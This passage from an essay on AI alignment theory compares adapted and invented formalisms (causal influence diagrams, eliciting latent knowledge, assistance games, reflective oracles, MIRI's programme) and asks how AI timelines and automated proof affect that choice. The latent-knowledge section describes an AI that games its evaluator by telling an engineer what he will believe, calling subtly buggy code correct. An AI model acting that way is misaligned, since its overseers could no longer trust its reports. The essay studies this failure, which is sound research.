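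They also trained agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

These results resolve much of the old confusion and complete a pattern in the existing theory. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and the new method derives a world model from a policy and a goal.

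The use for safety is more speculative. Richens and colleagues hope that overseers could extract a capable agent's model and use it to check plans in a domain the overseers don't understand. But even the toy environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, each needing its own series of questions, and a realistic environment has far too many to extract this way. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work. They also point out that the theorem shows the information is in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

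### Who extended the world-model theorems

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and that it sees the full state of the world. Within a year, two researchers outside DeepMind had relaxed both assumptions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that an agent cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising, as long as its failure rate is below one half, although the recovered model is less accurate. Randomising might have helped because it sometimes lets a program solve a problem without understanding it deeply. For example, a simple randomised test can tell whether a number is prime using facts about arithmetic known for centuries, while the fast test without randomness needed much more theory. Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough, and that the error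 can then shrink in proportion to log n / n instead of 1/√n. For n = 10,000, leaving constants aside, that is about 0.001 instead of 0.01.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, required the agent to do well only on average across a set of tasks. The proof treats each task as a bet between two options. If the options succeed 80% and 20% of the time, an agent that picks the wrong one in 10% of cases succeeds 74% of the time, a loss of 7.5% relative to the best choice. An agent with a smaller loss must pick the wrong option less often, so it must know something about which is better. If the options succeed 51% and 49% of the time, guessing at random loses only about 2%, so good performance is very little evidence that the agent knows which is better.

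When the agent cannot see the full state, two different hidden worlds may look the same in every test, so nobody can recover the true one from the agent's behaviour. Nayebi proved that the agent must still remember enough to distinguish situations that call for clearly different bets. The result depends on the choice of tasks, because an agent need not track a difference that its tasks never test.

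These results use adapted mathematics, but agent foundations researchers share the interest in what every capable agent must contain. Cifuentes works at Dovetail, the agent foundations group. Nayebi's term "selection theorem" comes from John Wentworth, who hopes for a theory that predicts roughly what any agent will do. Both papers by Richens also refer to Wentworth's criticism of the good regulator theorem.

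Causal influence diagrams have also been adopted for reasons unrelated to safety. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends a version of them to economics, for example to model how people divide their income between spending and saving. This version allows for limited memory and for people whose patience changes over time. The paper lists detecting reward tampering, deception and manipulation among the earlier uses of such models. The founding group, Causal Incentives, lists papers at most of the main AI conferences, and the 2024 world-model paper received an honourable mention for an outstanding paper award at ICLR. Conference acceptance partly reflects familiarity with a formalism, but an economist who builds on it must also find it useful.

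### Eliciting latent knowledge

The most direct result on a named safety problem came in June 2026 and concerned eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training a capable AI to report honestly what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. Paul Christiano and colleagues posed the problem in 2021 and discussed it mostly in words. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), including Everitt and Richens, stated it with causal influence diagrams and proved that a large class of training methods cannot guarantee a solution.

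The formal version uses two diagrams, one for the actual world and one for the AI's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it is correct in the first diagram, and honest if it gives the value the AI considers most likely in the second. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman can therefore be honest without being truthful. The developers' feedback can depend only on what they observe, so no arrow in the diagram runs directly from a hidden variable to the AI's reward.

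Suppose developers train an AI to say whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. An honest AI reports its own best guess, while what Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator predicts what the engineer will think. If the engineer always misses a certain kind of bug, an AI earns the most reward by calling code with that bug correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.

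Even if the engineer marks 1,000 pieces of code without a mistake, the honest AI and the simulator can give the same 1,000 answers and earn the same reward. They differ only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. A training method that chooses between AIs only by their behaviour in training does not favour the honest one, so it may produce the simulator.

The second theorem is simple once the definitions are in place, and Christiano and colleagues had already described an AI that simulates its human judges. The theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely that is, so it is compatible with honest AIs being the usual result. The formal work clarifies which methods the argument covers. A method that examines the AI's internal workings does not choose by behaviour alone, so the theorem does not rule it out. That gives people who study the inside of neural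 networks a definite reason to work on this problem, though Friedl and colleagues do not offer a solution.

The theorem about predictable mistakes relies on Richens and Everitt's 2024 result and shares its restriction to decisions that do not affect the world. According to Friedl and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan partly removed that restriction in 2025.

In the world-model theorems, Richens and his co-authors can work out an agent's model of the world from its behaviour because they assume that its goal is known. Behaviour is not enough in the problem of latent knowledge because the goal itself is uncertain, and could be to give honest answers or to give answers that the engineer will like. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt study the related question of what past behaviour implies about a competent agent's choices after its environment changes.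 In general, they can only calculate bounds on how much better one action is than another from the agent's point of view. An observer can be sure that the agent will avoid an action only if the bounds show that it is worse than some alternative.

### Assistance games on a larger scale

For years, experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, so critics could say that the approach worked only in toy problems. In the game used by *AssistanceZero*, an AI helps a person build a house in the block-building video game Minecraft and has to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the person has in mind.

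A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The researchers tried rewarding it only for its own correct blocks, which helped a little. They noted that this was no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building. Their own algorithm trains a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next action, then plans ahead with a search like the one the AlphaZero program uses in chess.

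The researchers compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a skilled human helper:

| | Trained to imitate a helper | Trained by the assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Building actions by a simulated person (245 when alone) | 241 | 179 |
| Share of the house built by the assistant | 3% | 26% |
| Average rating by real people, out of 5 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

People rated an expert human helper 4.0. The researchers did not compare their assistant with one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, because that method does not fit this setting easily. They proposed applying assistance games to language models as future work.

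The study also tested the assumption that people act nearly optimally for their goals, which early work on assistance games had inherited from inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers needed simulated people to train an assistant. Simulated people who acted nearly optimally finished around 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The best simulation combined planning with imitation of recorded players and finished 26%. The assumption was badly wrong here, but the researchers could replace it and keep the rest of the formalism.

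This is the clearest case of a theory of safe AI leading to a trained system that helps people. However, the experiments measured only helpfulness, and nobody in the study tried to switch the assistant off. The claim that such assistants have less reason to deceive people still rests on theory.

In new theoretical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that a person and an assistant play many times. The person's goal can change from round to round, and the assistant sees only the person's action. If there are ten possible goals and each player has five actions, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of strategies to compare.

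Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoided checking every option by showing that the problem has diminishing returns, which let them use a well-studied branch of optimisation. They gave the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee. In the long run, the two players earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that 63% grows no faster than about T^(3/4), or about T^(1/2) if the players agree on a code in advance.

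The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which real people will not do exactly. It also assumes that the assistant does not influence the person's sequence of wants, although an assistant may well do so. In the same month, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* took a more practical approach. It solves the whole game exactly for problems in which a single action by the person can resolve the robot's uncertainty, and its strategies are simple enough to compute while the robot is running.

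### Singular learning theory and heuristic arguments

Singular learning theory is an example of mathematics imported from outside AI. Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to develop it for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. For example, a model might have two parameters, a and b, but use only their product. If the true product is zero, the model fits perfectly whenever either parameter is zero. Watanabe's measure of complexity, the learning coefficient, is then 1/2. Classical statistics bases complexity on the number of parameters, and the corresponding value is half that number, or 1.

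Neural networks have a lot of redundancy of this kind. Alignment researchers have estimated a local version of the learning coefficient during the training of small language models, and found that its changes coincide with stages in which the models acquire new abilities. Most of the theories in this debate have no such application to trained models. The researchers hope to use the coefficient one day to detect when a network has acquired a dangerous tendency, but a measure of complexity does not by itself distinguish a good tendency from a bad one.

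The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has tried to invent a formalism for a similar purpose. A "heuristic argument" is meant to formalize the reasoning people use when they cannot prove something. The method is to treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, then revise the estimate. Suppose a disaster requires two safeguards to fail, and each fails once in 1,000 cases. The first estimate of the disaster's probability is one in a million. If somebody notices that both safeguards use the same power supply, the estimate goes up. Such estimates would be valuable for AI systems because testing alone would need millions of trials to find a failure this rare.

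Christiano and two colleagues set out the idea in 2022 but had no complete definition of a good heuristic estimate. By 2024 the approach had given researchers a well-defined task for trained networks, when researchers at the centre tested ways of estimating how often small language models produce a given rare output. Methods that model the network's internal activity, which are closer to the centre's theory, beat plain random testing but did worse than an established statistical method that concentrates on the inputs most likely to produce the output.

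### A later use of reflective oracles

In 2015, researchers at MIRI and their collaborators introduced reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. They let agents predict one another without an endless chain of simulations.

Such questions can easily lead to paradox. A program might query the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle may answer at random when the two outputs are exactly equally likely. If it says "yes" half the time, the program outputs each number half the time, so the random answer is allowed. The market in logical induction avoids a similar paradox by requiring traders' orders to vary gradually with price.

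Nate Soares listed reflective oracles among MIRI's achievements in 2018, and researchers outside MIRI have since built on the idea. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses it to fix a failure in AIXI, whose hypotheses don't include the true environment when that environment contains another AIXI. The repaired predictor's hypotheses are all the universes that a program with access to a certain oracle could produce. Some of these universes contain the predictor itself, so some programs must be able to simulate its reasoning. They can because the oracle answers questions about the predictor's overall forecast, which combines the forecasts of all its hypotheses. The true universe is then among the hypotheses even if it contains other predictors of the same kind, and the predictions converge to the truth.

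This is good evidence that an invented object can be useful to people who did not invent it. A theory of several learning agents needs a way for them to model one another, and MIRI had found one ten years earlier. But no computer can run such an oracle exactly, so the result, like AIXI, defines ideal behaviour. It also does not establish that the agents will be safe.

### MIRI's undisclosed programme

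MIRI's largest attempt at invention was the programme it introduced in 2017 and described more fully in its 2018 update. It was more practical than logical induction or reflective oracles. Soares wrote that MIRI wanted entirely new foundations for optimisation, transparent and possible to align from the start, as an alternative to the gradient descent that trains neural networks. The researchers wrote much of their experimental software in Haskell. They also thought engineers could now speed up the work, which only an unusual kind of mathematician could do before. Soares wrote that none of them expected the research to end soon.

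By late 2019, MIRI felt that it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. One reason was that progress was too slow given how soon they expected very capable AI. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the organisation was scaling the programme back. Some staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue parts of it.

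Soares did not know whether the cause of the failure was MIRI's own execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Outsiders can't tell either, because MIRI kept the technical details private. This makes it hard for other researchers to know whether they should avoid the theory or might succeed with the same ideas by executing them better.

The failure is stronger evidence against the hope that a small group could replace gradient descent within a few years than against inventing mathematics in general. MIRI had continued its work on agent foundations alongside the programme, and it named two public results, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, as its most interesting of 2020. Both were open to outside criticism from the start. Garrabrant soon replaced Cartesian frames with factored sets, and work on infra-Bayesianism has since produced the learning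 theorems that Matolcsi found lacking.

### How far the comparison can decide the choice

The table gives short answers to the four questions. "Partly" covers a wide range, and another reader might fill in some cells differently.

| Line of work | Proof about a named safety question | Used on a trained model | Extended by outsiders | Cleared up a shared confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal influence diagrams | Yes, incentives and honesty | Small agents | Yes | Yes, whether capable agents need world models |
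| Assistance games | Yes, the off switch | Yes, a Minecraft assistant | Yes | Yes, when a machine gains by deferring |
| Singular learning theory | No | Small language models | Yes | Partly |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Indirectly | Toy agents | Yes | Partly |
| Factored space models | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Logical induction | No | No | A little | Yes, how to doubt a theorem |
| Reflective oracles | No | No | Yes | Yes, how agents can model one another |
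| Heuristic arguments | No | Small language models | A little | Not yet |
| MIRI's 2017 programme | None published | None published | Not possible | None published |

Adapted work is clearly ahead on the first two questions. The invented formalisms do best on the fourth, which is what Soares said they were for. But we can't tell from the table which approach the next researcher should take, because the two approaches did not have equal chances.

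One reason is that far more researchers know reinforcement learning, game theory and causal graphs than have ever worked on agent foundations. Suppose that each year of a researcher's time has a 2% chance of producing an important result, whichever approach they take. In ten years, a group of 50 people can expect ten such results. A group of five can expect one, and has a 36% chance of producing none. A small group's lack of results is therefore weak evidence that its approach is worse.

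Ten years is also a short time for foundational work, and researchers took that long to find the use for reflective oracles described above. Counting from 2016 favours adaptation because it leaves out the earlier work on the adapted formalisms. Everitt and colleagues, for example, started with influence diagrams that decision analysts had been developing since the 1980s and with decades of work by Pearl. Someone choosing a method today can use that work without repeating it, so the head start is a real advantage even if it isn't evidence of better judgment.

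Some of these questions favour adapting existing formalisms. A theory is easier to try on a trained model if it is written in terms of states, actions and rewards, and outsiders more readily extend mathematics they already know. The fourth question favours new formalisms, but it is the hardest to answer objectively. In 2018 Soares wrote that people would have to judge MIRI's new work mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. An organisation that accepts this standard has few ways of finding out that it is wrong, although MIRI did eventually conclude that its programme had failed.

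Credit is also hard to assign when a result draws on both approaches. People who thought that existing training methods missed something important posed the problem of latent knowledge, and others then stated it in a borrowed formalism. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines Hutter's theory of ideal agents with MIRI's way around self-reference. Even within one paper, the formalism may deserve only part of the credit. People could see without any diagram that training behaviour cannot distinguish two AIs that behave identically in training, but the diagrams made it possible to define honesty exactly and to use the earlier theorem about world models.

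The record counts against some of the stronger claims. Soares suspected that people could not yet name the alignment problem precisely, but researchers have since used established mathematics to state several parts of it, such as the off switch and latent knowledge, and prove theorems about them. Dewey's doubts about the usefulness of complete theories look more justified after ten years, since nobody has used logical induction or reflective oracles to find or fix a fault in a trained system.

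But one assumption in the work on latent knowledge supports the case for inventing new formalisms. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If they don't, the developers may ask about something that matches nothing in the AI's model, and it is unclear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues accept that this could make the problem hard to define for very advanced systems. A causal influence diagram cannot solve this, because someone has to choose the variables before drawing it. Garrabrant's factored sets do address which variables are basic, but so far only in small examples worked out by hand.

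## How limited time and automated proof affect the choice

Researchers took ten years to find the best use so far of reflective oracles, and a theorist who starts on a new formalism today may not have that long. Some forecasters expect AI to overtake human researchers in 2027. AI can also now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, which could make theoretical work much faster.

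### Whether new foundations would come too late

MIRI did more than any other organisation to establish agent foundations, but its leaders now doubt there is time for it. In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. In June, MIRI (2024) said it was parting with its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but AI was advancing so quickly that they had come to doubt the team would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

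The two of them also think people should find ways to enhance human minds before attempting to align very capable AI. If they are right, the choice between adapting and inventing hardly matters yet. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. She wanted to keep a substantial focus on research, and suggested using the organisation's experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

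Forecasts have become much shorter since autumn 2023, when the median answer among MIRI's researchers was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away, or about 2032. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) on 10 November 2026. They all expect that at some point in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

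Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. Forecasts that change this much in three months could change again in either direction, but a theorist can't count on having until 2032.

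Suppose that an addition to an existing formalism takes one year to become useful and a new formalism takes ten. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance of very capable AI in two years, and a 20% chance that it takes more than ten, perhaps because governments intervene. The addition is then certain to be ready in time, but the new formalism has only a 20% chance. Inventing is the better choice only if the new formalism, when ready in time, would be more than five times as valuable as the addition. Short timelines therefore make invention less attractive, but someone who thinks existing concepts cannot express the alignment problem may well believe that a new formalism would be that valuable.

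### Manheim's reply

David Manheim, who helped sort the arguments for MIRI's programme into four groups, thinks it is too early to give up on mathematical safety research. He argues that people who say there are only a few years left are assuming that attempts to slow AI down will fail. If those attempts succeed, theorists will have more time, and if they fail, every approach is less likely to work, including experimental ones. In the example above, raising the chance of a long delay from 20% to 40% would halve the advantage a new formalism needs, from five times to two and a half times.

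He also points out that experimental researchers often study problems that theorists identified years earlier, so foundational work can be useful before it is complete. He doubts that it takes much away from other work, because not everyone who is good at this kind of mathematics is equally suited to experiments on neural networks.

Another of Manheim's arguments now looks weaker. He expects methods for aligning AI of roughly human ability to fail on systems far beyond it. He hoped that human oversight and regulation could control the earlier systems for some time, optimistically a decade or two, while theorists prepared for the later ones. Lifland and colleagues think that AI could go from replacing researchers to beating experts at almost everything in only months.

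The argument about policy is stronger, but a commenter on MIRI's June announcement asked why an organisation that wants a pause would stop supporting the research a pause is meant to make time for. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. MIRI's decision was therefore partly a judgment about the research itself, not only about the time available.

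Limited time is also a problem for Kosoy's agenda. In 2023, she was fairly optimistic in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that it would lead to a solution, but found it much harder to say whether it would do so in time. She thought progress had been good for the hours people had put in, but that most of the work was still ahead. She hoped to speed it up by recruiting more people.

### From MIRI to Resolution

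Abram Demski lost his job when MIRI closed his team, and he asked readers for monthly donations in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He planned to continue much the same research, but in the open. Contrary to some views at MIRI, he had come to think that secrecy slows research considerably by cutting off feedback. He was also interested in using AI to speed up safety research.

He has since found a place to try this. Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat have joined Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders were researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to alignment. Resolution plans to pursue many theoretical and experimental approaches at once and to automate as much of the work as possible. Its funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M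 grant from Coefficient Giving* gives the terms as $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The $108 million alone is almost 30 times what the funder gave MIRI in 2017, though it pays for a much wider range of work than agent foundations.

Jeremy Gillen, another member of the new team, writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. Gillen thinks delaying or stopping the race towards superintelligence is generally a higher priority. The team joined Resolution partly to find out whether AI could speed up its research, and Gillen does not know how much AI will help.

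### What a checked proof settles

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from the expected number. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

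The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They had confirmed four things:

- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis.
- Several independent programs accept the proof.
- The standard statement is itself correct.

Computers did most of the work on the first three. For the fourth, people had to read the formal statement and agree that it correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

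If a company released 17 million lines of Lean to prove that its AI is safe, outsiders could check the proof just as quickly, but they would still have to decide whether its definition of "safe" was the right one, and no library has a definition that experts accept. Checking the proofs of the off-switch theorems would not have answered Carey's objection, because it concerned an assumption. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes more generally that checking a proof does not show that it captures the problem people had in mind. The survey lists generating concepts and conjectures among five priorities for future work.

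### Why established formalisms may gain more

A researcher who works in an established formalism can give an AI many exact statements to prove. For example, Appel and Kosoy left a gap between their upper and lower bounds on regret, and a researcher could ask an AI for a proof that narrows it. A researcher who wants a proof about what it means to "aim" an AI system must define aiming first.

One commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 discussion of how mathematicians are reacting to automation, gave the example of counterlogicals. These are answers to questions about what would happen if a mathematical fact were different. They come up in decision theory because the output of a program is a mathematical fact. When a program evaluates what would happen if it chose a box that it does not in fact choose, it is evaluating something logically impossible. The commenter pointed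 out that counterlogicals don't exist, so even listing the properties they ought to have takes philosophical progress. The inventors of logical induction had an easier starting point, because other people had already listed most of the properties they wanted.

Automated proof could speed up extending a known theory much more than inventing a new one. Suppose two projects each take ten months. The first extends a known theory, which takes two months of setting up the problem and eight of proving theorems. The second invents a theory, which takes eight months of finding definitions and two of proving theorems. If proof became instant, the first project would take two months, making it five times as fast, and the second would take eight, making it 1.25 times as fast.

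But this calculation treats finding definitions and proving theorems as separate jobs. Researchers often learn that a definition is bad by trying to prove things with it. Suppose someone has to try 40 definitions before finding a good one, and each takes a week to think of and four weeks to explore. The search takes 200 weeks. If an AI can explore each definition instantly, the search takes 40 weeks, so invention also becomes five times as fast.

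MIRI's history gives some support to both calculations. Its researchers reached logical induction after noticing a conflict between two simpler methods, and an AI that could prove such things on request might have saved them months. But Garrabrant gave up Cartesian frames because he judged that they mostly failed to capture time, and he would have had to make that judgment himself even with a faster supply of theorems about them.

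An invented formalism also produces exact questions once its definitions are settled. For example, Garrabrant did not know whether a computer could always work out the order of variables in a factored set, even in principle. That question is now as suitable for an AI as any question about bandits. Automated proof is least useful to researchers who are still looking for their definitions, as many in agent foundations are.

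### Proofs that nobody has read

The usefulness of an automated proof also depends on why the researcher wanted it. Kosoy wants to prove that particular AI designs are aligned. If the assumptions fit the real system, such a proof is just as good even if no one has read it. Soares wanted deconfusion, which happens in people's heads, so a proof that nobody understands achieves little.

The author of *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* (2026), who works at AIXI Labs, has thought about this from the second point of view. The article calls much of the mathematics in agent foundations "scrying", or studying one thing closely in the hope of getting ideas about another. MIRI did not intend to build an AI out of logical induction, for example, but hoped to become less confused about embedded agency by working on it. Its author considers three imaginary oracles:

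- One says only whether a statement is provable. It could show which definitions have interesting theorems, but settling all of the author's current conjectures would not speed up the research much, because the ideas for new conjectures come from the proofs.
- One supplies proofs. This would be substantially more useful, though the author worries that researchers who only read proofs will get less practice in thinking than those who write them.
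- One writes a good textbook on any mathematical topic. The author calls this a "game changer", because it would supply whole new ways of thinking about alignment.

Current AI is a weak version of the second oracle, and the author suspects that it may become better at establishing that things are true than at explaining why. A commenter added that mathematicians often choose a famous problem because they expect that solving it will force them to develop a theory of the whole area. If an AI solves the problem with standard techniques, people get the answer without that theory.

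Plentiful proofs could also make it more tempting to study formalisms for their own sake. The AIXI Labs author thinks academic learning theory stalled because researchers became absorbed in small Markov decision processes, Nash equilibria and similar topics in this way. People who adapt known mathematics tend to start from these formalisms, which come with high-status open problems. AI will make it easy to solve one after another without learning anything about safety. The author thinks agent foundations is highly prone to the same fault, with its detours into category theory and formal proof. Researchers who build models of real neural networks probably have some protection, because they can check whether the models' predictions come true.

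### What alignment theorists report

A theorist who works with David Lorell described the pair's experience with AI in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026). Lorell tried to hand some part of the work to an AI at least once a day on average. The models were most useful as "Google Search Plus Plus", for finding known facts relevant to the problem. They sometimes completed technically dense but conceptually simple proofs, and they had begun to speed up the pair's coding dramatically. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing words that sounded relevant but made no sense. Asked later about newer models, the theorist said they were better at what the old ones already did fairly well, and that it was too early to judge them on new theory.

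This is one small team's experience, and the models have improved since. Still, it fits the view that AI helps more with existing mathematics than with new concepts.

AI can produce many research questions. While the mathematician Lionel Levine was writing a survey to draw mathematicians into AI safety, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems for it, in eight research agendas. He has published them for others to work on. Someone still has to find out which of these problems matter, and that takes more work when there are more problems.

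Progress has been faster where success is easy to measure. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on AI systems that devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. An AI can try hundreds of ideas against a benchmark, but no benchmark can test whether a definition of agency is the right one.

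Resolution's founders hope theory can provide part of the missing check on work that only looks like progress. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", since it gives a second way to screen out such work. But they suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and admit that current AI has less of the judgment this requires than the best human researchers. They are not confident that automation will work in time.

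Even a large speed-up might not be enough. In the discussion among mathematicians, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, roughly estimated that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades would still not come close to solving the problem. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he would rather see people work on enhancing human intelligence.

There is still a case for keeping a few people working on new foundations now. One commenter on MIRI's June 2024 announcement wanted such research to be ready for a period when AI could do much of the work. Researchers who already had good questions and half-finished definitions could then use the AI's help at once. The period might be very short, though. The AIXI Labs author expects that by the time AI is better than people at finding new mathematical ideas for safety, "we are probably already dead".
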